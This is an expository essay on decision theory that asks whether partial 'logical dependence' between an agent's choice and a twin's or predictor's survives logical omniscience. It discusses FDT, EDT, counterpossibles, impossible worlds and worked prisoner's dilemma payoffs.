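# Whether graded logical dependence reflects only an agent's logical ignorance

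## What does it mean for one computation to depend partly on another?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose among actions, given what it believes and wants. Usually the agent can work out what each action would cause and pick the one with the best results. That method becomes doubtful when other agents reason much as the agent does, or when predictors have studied its reasoning. The agent's decision is then evidence about what the others decide, even if no signal passes between them. Several decision theories count this link as a reason to choose one action over another. They also allow the link to be partial, so another agent's choice may depend on the first agent's strongly or only a little.

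One event can depend partly on another in the ordinary causal way, as when heavy rain makes a late train more likely without guaranteeing it. But some of these theories treat a choice as the output of a program, and the output of a given program on a given input is a matter of logic, like the sum of two numbers. It is much less clear what it would mean for one such output to depend on another to the extent of, say, 60%.

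### The twin prisoner's dilemma

The usual example is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, give the game to an agent and her perfect psychological twin. The two sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate. They know that they reason in the same way, from the same considerations. The agent's winnings are as follows, and the twin's mirror them:

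| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Agent defects** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The dollars stand for utility, meaning how much the agent values an outcome, so a second million would be worth as much to her as the first.

Causal decision theory (CDT), which judges an action by what it causes, recommends defecting. The agent's choice has no effect on the twin's, and defecting brings her $1,000 more in either column of the table. The twin reasons the same way, so both defect and each leaves with $1,000. The case for cooperating starts from their similarity. If they reason alike, they will either both cooperate or both defect, and the agent would much prefer that both cooperate.

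Decades earlier, the philosopher David Lewis had analysed a game with the same sums. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, Lewis (1979) argued that each prisoner faces Newcomb's problem. In that problem, a predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if the predictor expects the agent to leave a visible thousand dollars untouched. One way to predict what someone will do is to build a replica of them, put it in the same situation and watch what it does. The other prisoner is such a replica, though perhaps a poor one. Lewis accepted many kinds of replica, including an atom-for-atom duplicate, a pattern of bits in a computer and beads on an abacus, and he thought that even a bad replica could have some predictive power.

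Lewis nevertheless said that he would defect, no matter how alike the players were or how certain they were that they would decide alike. He reasoned that the agent has no causal influence over whether she gets the million, so she may as well take the thousand too. One can therefore accept that the two choices are linked, and even agree on how closely, while denying that the link is a reason to cooperate.

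### Decision functions and calculators

Yudkowsky and Soares defend functional decision theory (FDT), in which an agent sees herself as choosing the output of a fixed mathematical function that her decision process computes. This decision function takes her beliefs and goals as inputs and returns an action. She asks which output would have the best results, given that something outside her body may also compute the same function.

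A function is an abstract rule, such as addition. A computation is a specific program run on a specific input, such as an addition program run on 6288 and 1048, or a decision program run on a description of the twin dilemma. The program and input together determine the output, so running the program again on the same input gives the same answer unless the machine malfunctions.

Suppose that two working calculators are both computing 6288 + 1048. Someone who sees the first display 7336 can be nearly certain that the second displays 7336 as well. They agree because both are adding the same two numbers, even though they aren't connected and their circuits may have little in common. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence. When two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both subjunctively depends on that function. The twins in the dilemma are related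 in the same way, except that the function they share outputs "cooperate" or "defect" instead of a sum.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the two calculators' displays would match even without a common cause. Since any two calculators on Earth share a good deal of history, they imagine the second one on the far side of the universe, where another species has discovered arithmetic independently. On their account, causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. For example, a scribe in Paris who copies down whatever her calculator displays would have written something else had it displayed something else, and this dependence runs through an ordinary physical process.

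Unlike the matching sums, some matches are mere coincidence. Suppose the scribe's calculator in Paris is pink and another, in Tokyo, happens to be pink too. If the scribe had bought a green one, the Tokyo calculator would still be pink, because neither colour depends on the other.

The dependence described so far is all or nothing, but in real cases it is usually partial. A cosmic ray may disrupt a calculator's circuits, an observer may misread the display, or a predictor's model of an agent may be rough. In such cases, Yudkowsky and Soares write, the interdependence is "weakened, but not eliminated". In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Soares and Levinstein (2017) similarly consider a twin that runs only a close approximation of the agent's algorithm, and say the FDT agent still cooperates. They concede that a full statement of the theory would need an account of similarity between algorithms,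 which they leave for later work. FDT therefore allowed for partial dependence from the start but had no measure of it. A single measure may not cover every case, because a calculator that occasionally breaks down differs from a sound program that only resembles another.

### How two theories use the link

Evidential decision theory (EDT) also recommends cooperating with the twin, but for a different reason. For each action, an EDT agent supposes she has learned that she performed it and estimates how good the world is likely to be. The value of an action *a* is the sum, over all possible outcomes *o*, of P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*), where P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of the outcome given the action and U(*o*) is the outcome's utility. She performs the action that would be the best news. Learning that she had cooperated would be excellent evidence that her twin had too, so she cooperates.

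An FDT agent imagines that her decision function has a certain output, changing everything that subjunctively depends on that output and holding the rest fixed. When she imagines that the output is "cooperate", the twin's choice changes along with her own, because the same function produces both.

EDT and FDT make different recommendations when a correlation does not come from a shared function. In Soares and Levinstein's blackmail case, a homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor, who knows whether the rumour is true, writes to her asking for $1,000. The predictor sends the letter only if either the house is free of termites and she will pay on receiving the letter, or the house has termites and she will not pay. Once she has the letter, paying would be conclusive evidence that the house has no termites, so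 EDT recommends that she pay. FDT recommends that she refuse, because termites do not compute her decision function and whether the house has them does not vary with its output.

EDT therefore needs only conditional probabilities, whatever explains them, whereas FDT needs a map of which things in the world vary with the output of the agent's decision function. Yudkowsky and Soares represent this map as a graph and assume that the agent already has it. They say that working out the graph from observation is perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. The problem is hard partly because imagining a different output for a fixed function means reasoning with a counterpossible, a conditional whose "if" part is logically impossible.

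### The degree of dependence

Let q_C be the probability that the other player cooperates given that the agent cooperates, and q_D the probability that the other player cooperates given that the agent defects. The degree of dependence is q_C − q_D. It is 1 for a perfect twin, 0 for a player whose choice is unrelated to the agent's, and negative for a player who tends to do the opposite. The formula is the same for EDT and FDT, but EDT uses ordinary conditional probabilities, while FDT uses the probabilities in the imagined case where the decision function has the given output.

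The expected value of cooperating is

q_C × $1,000,000,

since a lone cooperator receives nothing. The expected value of defecting is

q_D × $1,001,000 + (1 − q_D) × $1,000,

which simplifies to q_D × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Cooperating is the better choice when

q_C × $1,000,000 > q_D × $1,000,000 + $1,000,

and dividing through by a million gives the condition

q_C − q_D > 0.001.

A degree of dependence of one part in a thousand is the break-even point. Some sample cases show how little else matters:

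| The other player | q_C | q_D | Degree | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect twin | 1 | 0 | 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Matches the agent 99% of the time | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.98 | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Generous stranger, no link | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | $900,000 | $901,000 |
| Probable defector, slight link | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 | $50,000 | $41,000 |

The agent does best to defect against the generous stranger, who will very likely cooperate, and to cooperate with someone who will very likely defect. Her best choice depends on how much the probability that the other player cooperates changes between supposing that she cooperates and supposing that she defects, not on how high that probability is.

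In the symmetric case, the other player matches cooperation and defection with the same probability, m. Then q_C = m and q_D = 1 − m, so the degree of dependence is 2m − 1. The condition 2m − 1 > 0.001 becomes m > 0.5005, which is barely above chance.

Lewis reached the same figure without assuming symmetry. He averaged the probability that the replica matches the agent given that she takes the thousand and the probability that it matches her given that she declines it. He showed that declining is better in expectation when this average exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r is the ratio of the smaller prize to the larger, here 0.001. In the present notation the two probabilities are 1 − q_D and q_C, and their average is (1 + q_C − q_D)/2, so his condition is that the degree of dependence, q_C − q_D, exceeds r.

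The threshold is so low only because a thousand dollars is so little beside a million. Raise the smaller prize to $400,000, so that mutual defection pays $400,000 each and a lone defector gets $1,400,000, and the threshold rises to 0.4. An agent who puts the degree at 0.3 should then defect, and one who puts it at 0.5 should cooperate. At stakes like these it is no longer enough to know that some link exists. (The difference q_C − q_D decides the case by itself only because defecting adds the same amount in both columns of the payoff table. In a game where the two gains differ, the agent needs q_C and q_D separately.)

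### Two kinds of uncertainty

In all the partial cases, q_C and q_D are probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, so they express someone's uncertainty. Uncertainty about what a computer will do comes in two kinds, which *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) separates with an example. Suppose an observer knows exactly which algorithm a computer runs. She might still be unable to say what the output will be because the input came from a coin toss that she did not see. Or she might know everything about the set-up but not have had time to work out the output, for instance if the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd or even.

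She may well assign a probability of one half in both cases, but she would resolve the two uncertainties differently. To learn how the coin fell, she has to look at it or at something it has affected. This is empirical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about how the world is. She can find the digit of pi by calculation alone. Her uncertainty about the digit is logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from things she already knows.

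Garrabrant and colleagues (2016) also gave the example of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. Mathematicians then had a good deal of evidence for it but no proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) records that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge announced that a proof had been found and formally verified. The hypothesis was just as true in 2016, but by 2026 people had worked out more.

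Standard probability theory handles the coin better than the digit. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the digit is in fact odd. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is odd, because in the logician's sense of "implies", a true statement implies every other true statement. Anyone who obeys the rule must therefore be at least as sure that the digit is odd as that 1 + 1 = 2, even if she hasn't done the calculation. The theory thus rules out a probability of one half, which seems reasonable before she has calculated the digit. Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of this problem back to at least 1950. Their partial solution, logical induction, assigns probabilities to logical statements and refines them over time.

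An agent facing another player may have both empirical and logical uncertainty. Her empirical uncertainty may be about which program the other player runs, or whether its hardware is reliable. But suppose she has the full code and input of both programs. They share most of their code but differ in one long subroutine whose effect she has not traced. She judges it 80% likely that the two programs return the same answer, whichever answer her own returns. Then q_C is 0.8 and q_D is 0.2, which gives a degree of dependence of 0.6 even though nothing in the example is random.

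Each of those programs has exactly one output on its input, and an agent who knew every logical truth would know both outputs. The figure of 0.6 seems to be available only to an agent who has not worked them out, so it may describe her ignorance rather than a real relation between the two computations. If so, it is unclear whether anything makes 0.6, rather than 0.2, the correct figure for someone in her position.

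## Why does partial dependence seem to vanish for an agent that knows all logic?

The agent who arrived at 0.6 had read both programs but had not traced the subroutine in which they differ. Suppose that a logically omniscient agent takes her place, someone who knows every logical and mathematical truth, including the output of every computation that halts. The argument that she has no room for partial dependence goes like this:

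1. Each player's choice is the output of a definite program on a definite input, so logic alone settles it.
2. An omniscient agent who has both programs and both inputs in front of her therefore knows both outputs.
3. A partial degree of dependence requires q_C or q_D to lie strictly between 0 and 1.
4. An agent who knows both outputs has no such intermediate probabilities.
5. So only an agent who is ignorant of some logic can assign a partial degree.

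Logic determines each choice by the definition of a computation, provided that neither player tosses a coin and no hardware fails. No real machine could know everything that the omniscient agent knows, but the idealisation does no harm, because the aim is to see what remains without ignorance of logic. Since q_C and q_D are each 0 or 1, their difference can only be 1, 0 or −1.

It is less certain that knowing both outputs rules out intermediate probabilities. Knowing the outputs settles the plain probability that the other player cooperates. But q_C and q_D are probabilities under a supposition, and one of the two suppositions is false. If the agent in fact cooperates, q_D concerns a case in which her program returns a different output from its actual one.

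The forum post *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* describes a robot that runs into the same difficulty. The robot learns its source code, believes that it may take either of two actions, and takes one. Later it simulates the code on the observations it had at the time and finds that the code outputs the action it took. The other action, which had seemed possible, now looks logically impossible. An agent that knows all logic has in effect run that simulation before she starts to deliberate.

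One way to complete the argument is to say that if the agent assigns every output probability 0 or 1, no correlation is left. Another is to say that two outputs are either the same or different, so they can't be partly linked. These two arguments are easy to confuse, but they have different consequences.

### Certainty removes full dependence as well

Suppose the omniscient agent knows that she and an exact copy of her both cooperate. She then assigns probability 1 to each of them cooperating, and probability 1 to both cooperating. Two events are statistically independent when their joint probability equals the product of their separate probabilities, and here 1 = 1 × 1. Under her probabilities, her choice and her copy's are therefore independent, even though she and her copy run the same program on the same input.

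Her degree of dependence does not even come out as 0. By the usual definition of conditional probability,

q_D = P(copy cooperates and agent defects) / P(agent defects) = 0/0,

which has no value. Since the degree is q_C − q_D, it has no value either.

The appeal to certainty eliminates full dependence along with partial dependence, which is more than most opponents of partial dependence want. Someone who thinks that 0.6 merely measures ignorance will usually still want to say that an agent's choice and her exact copy's are fully linked, as two working calculators are when they add the same numbers. But a person who already knows that 6288 + 1048 = 7336 learns nothing about one calculator's display by looking at the other's.

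The problem also has little to do with logic, because it arises for any agent who is certain what she will do. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) raises it against evidential decision theory (EDT). In a deterministic world, a sufficiently accurate description gives probability zero to every action the agent will not take, and she cannot condition on an event of probability zero. Yudkowsky and Soares consider Eve, an EDT agent facing Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 99% of the time. If Eve starts out certain that she will take only the closed box, she cannot evaluate taking both, so she takes only the closed box. Likewise, she takes both if she starts out certain that she will, and the predictor's accuracy makes no difference in either case.

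If an agent has a little doubt about which action she will take, the conditional probabilities are defined but still not useful. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent who is almost certain to take a poor action and will take the best one only if cosmic rays strike her circuits. Conditional on her taking the best action, she has been damaged and would pay a good deal to have herself reset, so the best action looks bad. She wants to know what would follow if she took it, but the conditional probabilities reflect what might lead her to take it.

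Complete knowledge leaves an agent with no decision to make. The forum writer Chris_Leong (2019) observes in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* that someone with perfect knowledge of an agent and its environment will usually find only one action consistent with the description, so "What should the agent do?" has a trivial answer. Even without omniscience, knowing that the agent maximises utility is enough to fix its action in any problem without ties. To weigh options at all, an agent must not know, or must pretend not to know, what it will choose. This requirement applies whether the agent is dealing with an exact copy of itself or a rough likeness, so it gives no reason to trust a degree of dependence of 1 but distrust one of 0.6.

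### A match can be an accident

The appeal to matching looks more promising because it seems to preserve dependence on an exact copy. An agent that knows all logic knows whether two outputs match, and they cannot be a 60% match. The dependence between them therefore also seems to be all or nothing, with a match counting as 1 and a mismatch as 0.

But a program that always cooperates, whatever it is given, also matches an agent who cooperates. It would have cooperated just the same had she defected, so the match is an accident, like the matching pink of the calculators in Paris and Tokyo. A mismatch can mislead too, since a program built to do the opposite of what the agent does never matches her and yet depends on her completely. For an agent who in fact cooperates, the possibilities are these:

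| The other program | If the agent cooperates | If the agent defects | Actual outputs match? | Degree of dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | cooperates | defects | yes | 1 |
| Always cooperates | cooperates | cooperates | yes | 0 |
| Always defects | defects | defects | no | 0 |
| Does the opposite | defects | cooperates | no | −1 |

Whether the outputs match therefore does not determine the degree of dependence. The exact copy and the program that always cooperates produce the same actual outputs and differ only in what they would do if the agent defected. So the fact that matching is all or nothing does not by itself show that dependence is too.

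Its conclusion may still be right, because every degree in the table is 1, 0 or −1. But the conclusion now rests on a different kind of fact, a definite answer to what the other program would return if the agent's program returned something else.

### An agent ignorant only of her own choice

Suppose an agent knows all logic except what she will do. She considers both cooperating and defecting possible, and on either supposition she can work out everything else. The other program then has one definite output on each supposition, so q_C and q_D are each 0 or 1. The degree is therefore 1, 0 or −1, and the four rows of the table cover every case.

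Partial degrees come back once she is also unsure which row describes the other program. Provided that this doubt is independent of her own choice,

q_C = P(acts like a copy) + P(always cooperates),

q_D = P(does the opposite) + P(always cooperates),

and so

q_C − q_D = P(acts like a copy) − P(does the opposite).

The earlier 0.6 fits this formula, with a probability of 0.8 for acting like a copy and 0.2 for doing the opposite. Once the agent had traced the subroutine, the degree would become 1 or −1. On this account, a partial degree is an average of all-or-nothing degrees, weighted by the agent's uncertainty about which one holds. The argument from omniscience is much better in this form, because it leaves the exact copy fully dependent and explains the degrees in between.

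It is hard to say what such an agent knows. If she doesn't know her own choice, she also can't know what her exact copy does, or anything else that would reveal that choice. Suppose she will cooperate. In the logician's sense of "if", a conditional is true whenever its "if" part is false, so "if I defect, the other program defects" and "if I defect, the other program cooperates" are both mathematical truths. Anyone who knew both could conclude that she does not defect, so she can't know both and remain ignorant of her own choice.

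Logic does not determine which conditional she should give up. If the other program is an exact copy of hers, it seems obvious that she should keep "if I defect, it defects". For a program that cooperates but only partly resembles hers, the degree of dependence is 1 if she keeps that conditional and 0 if she keeps "if I defect, it cooperates".

In an example from Leong, whether a person sees a link between their own choice and someone else's depends on which fact they know. Two people each choose A or B. Each will choose A if they learn that the other will choose A, and also if they learn that the other will choose the same as they do. A person who learns the first fact has reason to treat the other's choice as fixed, while a person who learns the second has reason to treat it as varying with their own. So if each learns a different fact, one sees a link and the other doesn't, even though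 both facts are true and both people choose A. Leong concludes that such dependence has more to do with a person's knowledge of the world than with the world itself.

Soares and Fallenstein describe a procedure that comes close to an agent ignorant only of her own choice. It is a version of updateless decision theory (UDT), a forerunner of FDT, and it works by searching for proofs. It runs through the possible outcomes from best to worst and, for each outcome, through the available actions. It stops at the first action for which standard arithmetic proves that, if the program outputs this action, this outcome follows. In a twin dilemma where exploiting the twin pays 3, mutual cooperation 2, mutual defection 1 and being exploited 0, no proof connects either action with 3. The search moves on to 2, finds a proof that cooperating leads there, and cooperates. (No computer could carry out the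 search in full, because it must determine whether a proof exists at all. Soares and Fallenstein offer it as a definition of the best choice.)

The same search goes wrong when it is run on a program that only outputs "Low". Suppose High pays 3, Med pays 2 and Low pays 1. Arithmetic proves that this program does not output Med. Since anything follows from a contradiction, arithmetic also proves that if the program outputs Med, the payoff is 3. If the search reaches Med before High, it recommends Med because of this vacuous proof.

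The procedure avoids this problem when it examines itself. Suppose arithmetic could prove that the procedure does not take some action. Arithmetic would then also prove that this action leads to the best outcome, so the search would stop in its first round. Stopping at that action would contradict the proof, so the search would have to stop at another action that does lead to the best outcome. Therefore, either the procedure gets the best outcome anyway, or no such proof exists and the conditionals it finds are genuine.

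The forum post *A different angle on UDT* explains that working out what the procedure does requires knowing that standard arithmetic is consistent, which the search cannot prove. A search based on a stronger theory of sets would recommend bad actions to the same procedure. So the conditionals that give an exact copy a degree of 1 also depend on a limit to what the search can prove, and they can fail if the search uses a little more mathematics.

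### Supposing that a program returns something else

The only way to make the table independent of anyone's ignorance is to read its entries as counterpossibles. For an agent who in fact cooperates, the whole column headed "If the agent defects" would then describe what follows from a logical impossibility.

In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein argue that a decision theory for deterministic agents needs counterpossible conditionals. A deterministic program in a deterministic world will select exactly one action. To identify the best action, one has to compare it with what would happen if the program selected another, which it never will. CDT has the same problem, because the agent's choice cannot change while her exact copy's stays the same. They therefore vary the algorithm's output, as FDT does, and ask which laws of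 logic this would violate and how the violation would affect other algorithms. They concede that these questions may be meaningless.

Yudkowsky and Soares considered a variant of FDT in which the agent asks what would happen if she ran a different program, and found that this makes the problem no easier. A machine could certainly have run another program, but in Newcomb's problem the predictor has studied the agent's actual decision function. For the prediction to match the imagined action, the agent must also imagine that everyone who predicts her function predicts as if it behaved like the substitute, which raises the original problem again.

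Leong still favours substitution, which means finding a function that resembles the agent's but returns the other answer, and putting it into every process linked to hers. Leong doesn't specify how the function must resemble the agent's. This hardly matters for an exact copy, because the substitute replaces the whole program. But if a program shares only half of the agent's code, someone has to decide how much of the substitute to write into it, and that decision determines the degree of dependence.

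Counterpossibles can supply degrees only if some are true and others are not, but on the standard view they are all true. Kocurek explains in *Counterpossibles* that the usual theories analyse "if A were so, B would be so" in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have been. The conditional is true if B holds in all the worlds most like ours in which A holds. When A is impossible there are no such worlds, so the conditional is trivially true, just as "every phone in the room is off" is true when the room contains no phones. David Lewis accepted this result, and wrote that one may respond to an impossible supposition with a shrug: "If that were so, anything you like would be true!"

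On the standard view, "if I had defected, my copy would have defected" and "if I had defected, my copy would have cooperated" are both true, so q_D would have to be both 0 and 1. The view therefore handles the case of an exact copy no better than the appeal to certainty did.

Kocurek reports a defence of the standard view by the philosopher Timothy Williamson. In it, someone answers "11" when asked "What is 5 + 7?" The claim that this answer would have been right if 5 + 7 were 13 sounds false. But if 5 + 7 were 13, then 5 + 6 would be 12, and after eleven more steps of the same kind 0 would be 1, so someone who gave 0 right answers would have given 1. Opponents reply that if 5 + 7 were 13, the laws of arithmetic would be different, so not all of the ordinary steps would be available. The same reply applies to programs. To stop a deduction from "my function returns defect" before it reaches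 every absurdity, one must say which steps of ordinary mathematics still hold.

Philosophers on the other side keep the analysis and add impossible worlds, which are ways that things could not have been. "If I had defected, my copy would have defected" is then true if the copy defects in the nearest worlds, possible or not, where the agent's function returns "defect". The best evidence for this side may come from mathematics. No algorithm can solve the halting problem, the task of determining whether any given program will stop. But an algorithm that was given the answers to the halting problem could determine which formulas of elementary logic are valid, which no algorithm can do otherwise. The philosopher Matthias Jenny argues, in work that Kocurek discusses, that claims of this type are counterpossibles and that the theory of computation needs them. The mathematicians who make these claims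 know that the halting problem has no algorithmic solution, so they are not reporting a gap in their knowledge.

That counts against the argument from omniscience, but only to a limited extent. Claims about what a solution to one problem would yield for another have definite answers because the theory specifies exactly what changes: an algorithm gets access to certain answers, and the rest of mathematics stays the same. Decision theory has no agreed rule for what changes if a program returns the wrong output. Claims about solutions also don't come in degrees, since access to the answers either makes the second problem solvable or does not.

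A different view, which Kocurek attributes to Barbara Vetter, suits the argument from omniscience much better. In one example, a detective has narrowed the suspects to Jones and Smith, then learns that Smith was abroad and concludes that Jones did it. "If it hadn't been Jones, it would have been Smith" is true as a remark about her earlier evidence but false as a remark about the circumstances, since Smith would still have been abroad. Vetter holds that counterpossibles are informative only when read as remarks about evidence. If she is right, a claim about what a fixed program would have returned always reflects somebody's state of information, whether the degree of dependence is 0.6 or 1.

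### Can nearness supply degrees?

Impossible worlds might seem to offer a scale for partial dependence. Standard theories treat similarity between worlds as a matter of degree, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds* (2009) extends this to impossible worlds. For example, a world in which every sentence is true seems less similar to ours than a world that differs only in that one man's T-shirt is both white all over and black all over.

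But nearness only determines which worlds to consult, not how strongly one program depends on another. In the nearest worlds where the agent's function returns "defect", q_D is 0 if the other program defects in all of them and 1 if it cooperates in all of them. For q_D to be 0.2, the other program would have to cooperate in some of these worlds and defect in the rest, and someone would have to assign each world a weight, because an ordering by nearness doesn't include weights.

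The ordering of worlds is disputed. Some philosophers hold that every possible world is nearer than any impossible one. On that view, the nearest worlds where the machine prints "defect" are ones with a fault in the agent's hardware, since a cosmic ray could cause that output. Her copy still cooperates there, so q_D is 1 and the degree of dependence is, strangely, 0 even for an exact copy. People often interpret such suppositions differently. In an example that Kocurek takes from the literature, a student writes a program that searches standard arithmetic for a contradiction and prints "Contradiction!" if it finds one. It sounds false to say that arithmetic would be consistent if the program printed this, because listeners assume that the program is working properly, even though that assumption leads them to an impossible world.

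FDT avoids the faulty-hardware reading because it makes its supposition about the function itself, and no cosmic ray can change what a function returns. But then all the worlds it considers are impossible, so a rule that ranks possible worlds ahead of impossible ones cannot rank them against each other. Another proposal in the Encyclopedia ranks worlds where only "necessarily" and "possibly" behave abnormally as nearer than worlds where "and" and "or" do too. That ranking has no evident connection to which programs' outputs change together.

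Philosophers also disagree about how much logic an impossible world must respect. Some admit worlds that obey no rule of inference except the trivial one from a statement to itself. In some of these worlds, the agent's function returns "defect" and her exact copy returns "cooperate". A defender of FDT will want to rank such worlds far away, on the ground that copies must agree. But that ranking assumes the dependence between copies, which the ordering was meant to explain. The Encyclopedia describes the structure and ordering of impossible worlds as "quite open".

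Weights do arise naturally in another use of impossible worlds. Models of knowledge that use only possible worlds imply that everyone knows all the logical consequences of what they know. To represent more realistic thinkers, philosophers add impossible worlds that a thinker has not yet ruled out. According to the Encyclopedia, Richard Pettigrew spreads a limited agent's probabilities over these worlds. Such probabilities could give q_D any value from 0 to 1, but they reflect the agent's ignorance. An omniscient agent has ruled out all the impossible worlds they depend on.

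### How much mathematics should stay fixed?

Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a satisfactory account of counterpossible reasoning, and they call this the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT. Ideally, they write, FDT would have an operator that takes any logical sentence and gives the agent's probabilities supposing that sentence is true. The operator could be used, for example, to find how likely the Riemann hypothesis would be if there were only finitely many twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by two). They do not know how to define this operator, and they note that no existing definition of conditional probability works with false logical sentences.

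They nevertheless call the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an open conjecture were false, even though one of the alternatives is probably contradictory. FDT also needs answers only to a narrow class of questions, such as how a predictor's forecast would change if the agent's function had a different output. People handle such questions fairly well in daily life, since they can often tell when others are predicting them and take that into account.

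The example of the mathematicians is a weak reply to the argument from omniscience, because people who reason about an open conjecture do not know whether it is true. When mathematicians do start from something they know to be false, they usually want to refute it. For example, to prove that there is no largest prime, they suppose that some prime p is the largest and show that p! + 1 would have a prime factor larger than p. The proof uses ordinary arithmetic to reach a contradiction, and an FDT agent must avoid reaching one.

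Narrowing the class of questions helps more. Reasoning about an exact copy requires only the rule that the same function on the same input gives the same output. That rule doesn't cover partial likenesses, which Soares and Fallenstein single out as the hard cases. They ask how a change in the agent's output should affect programs that correlate with her program without referring to it, or that rely on an imperfect model of her.

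Suppose that the agent's program and another player's share a subroutine that estimates the value of cooperating. Each program then processes the estimate in its own way, and both in fact cooperate. Now suppose that the agent's program had returned "defect" instead. If the subroutine's output stays the same and only the agent's later steps change, the other program still cooperates and the degree of dependence is 0. If the subroutine returns a low estimate and all the later steps stay the same, the other program may defect too, in which case the degree is 1. One could also change both, or alter some fact of arithmetic that both programs use. Each of these suppositions contradicts mathematics somewhere, and no mathematical fact determines which one is right. Averaging over them would produce a partial degree, but someone would first have to decide how much weight to give each.

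A reply to *A different angle on UDT* makes the same point with a small program. An agent's whole code is "return Low". The environment builds a payoff table by running three short programs in order. It enters 3 next to the output of the first, which returns High, then 2 next to the output of the second, which returns Med, then 1 next to the output of the third, which returns Low and is identical to the agent. It then looks up the agent's payoff in this table. What would the agent receive if "return Low" returned High?

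| What changes | What happens | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Only the agent | It returns High, and the table is as before | 3 |
| Only the program used to build the table | The table has no entry for Low, which the agent still returns | none |
| Both | The table's entry for High becomes 1, and the agent returns High | 1 |

The commenter sees no objective sense in which any of the three answers is correct. FDT has a reason to prefer the last, since the two programs compute the same function and so should change together, but that reason comes from FDT's own view of what depends on what. An agent who asks whether her twin "could" have acted differently from her must answer the same question, and the commenter suggests that CDT and its rivals disagree about the twin dilemma because they answer it differently.

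One answer to this objection is that every "what if" question requires such a choice. Baron, Colyvan and Ripley (2017), in *How Mathematics Can Make a Difference*, hold that anyone evaluating a counterfactual must carefully specify what stays fixed. They sketch a procedure for doing so when the question is how things outside mathematics would differ if a mathematical fact were different.

They are right that ordinary counterfactuals also require a choice about what to keep fixed. But physics offers a natural division between laws and states. To ask what would have happened if a coin had landed the other way, one can keep the laws of nature, change the state of the coin, and calculate the rest. Mathematics has no starting conditions that one could change while keeping its laws. People who adopted the same convention about what to keep would get the same definite answers. But in the example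 of the shared subroutine, different conventions give degrees of 0 and 1 for the same pair of programs, so the whole numbers depend on the convention as much as any fraction between them does.

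## Which kinds of partial dependence survive complete logical knowledge?

In the argument from omniscience, the agent knows both programs and both inputs. If she doesn't know one of these, she can know every logical truth and still be unsure what the other player will do. This uncertainty is empirical, and it can produce a partial degree of dependence that no calculation would change.

Consider again the agent who knows all logic except her own choice and whatever would reveal it.

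### Not knowing which program the other player runs

Suppose she is 70% sure that the other player is her exact copy and 30% sure that it is a machine that always defects. If she cooperates, the other player cooperates only if it is the copy, so q_C is 0.7. If she defects, the copy and the machine both defect, so q_D is 0. The degree of dependence is 0.7. She already knows how each program behaves, so she can't work out which one she faces by thinking further. She would have to look into the other room, and the degree would then become 1 or 0.

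*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) considers agents in parts of the universe too far apart to affect each other, who might all do better if each gave some weight to what the others want. Treutlein divides them into cooperators, who use the same or an equivalent decision procedure, and everyone else, whose actions are independent of the cooperators'. A cooperator who is unsure how similar another agent is assigns a probability to its being a cooperator too, and multiplies the gain she hopes for by that probability. At 0.7, a possible gain of 10 counts as 7. Treutlein argues that when there are many agents, one could get the same results by leaving similarity out of the model and giving less weight to agents whose similarity is in doubt. So partial dependence of this sort is just uncertainty about which kinds of agents exist.

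Treutlein also thinks the independence assumption is not entirely realistic. For example, a cooperator might believe that the others are more likely to defect if she cooperates. The others would then lower the degree instead of adding nothing to it.

The forum post *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* proposes a version of FDT with a similar structure. The agent looks for an isomorphism between her decision process and some other process, meaning a relabelling of inputs and outputs that makes the two compute the same function. With probability p the isomorphism holds and the other process responds accordingly; otherwise, its response doesn't depend on her decision.

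This p can combine empirical doubt about which program the machine next door runs with logical doubt about whether that program computes the same function as the agent's. Suppose she is 87.5% sure which program it is and 80% sure that this program matches hers, and suppose any other program's output would not depend on her choice. Her p is then 0.875 × 0.8 = 0.7. Complete logical knowledge would change it to 0.875 if the programs match or 0 if they don't, and only the doubt about the machine would remain.

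In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) trace such doubts to common causes. Two AI systems may come from the same base model, two organisms may share genes, or two agents may independently find the same solution to similar problems. An agent who is unsure whether any of this has happened has reason to treat her own behaviour as some evidence about the other agent's.

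### Faults and coin tosses

Suppose the agent is sure that the other player is her copy, but a fault in the copy's machine reverses its output one time in ten. Then q_C is 0.9, q_D is 0.1 and the degree is 0.8. Soares and Fallenstein consider an opponent who likewise takes the agent's action 90% of the time and the opposite action 10% of the time, and they say that cooperating seems prudent. If the fault instead jammed the output at "defect" one time in ten, q_C would be 0.9 and q_D would be 0, so the degree would be 0.9.

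Yudkowsky and Soares were writing about both imperfect models and nondeterministic agents when they said that interdependence could weaken without disappearing. Their worked version of Newcomb's problem shows how this happens. The predictor is accurate with probability 0.99, and everything else apart from the agent's choice is deterministic. An accurate predictor fills the closed box exactly when the agent will take only that box, and an inaccurate one does the reverse. The degree is therefore

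0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1) = 0.98.

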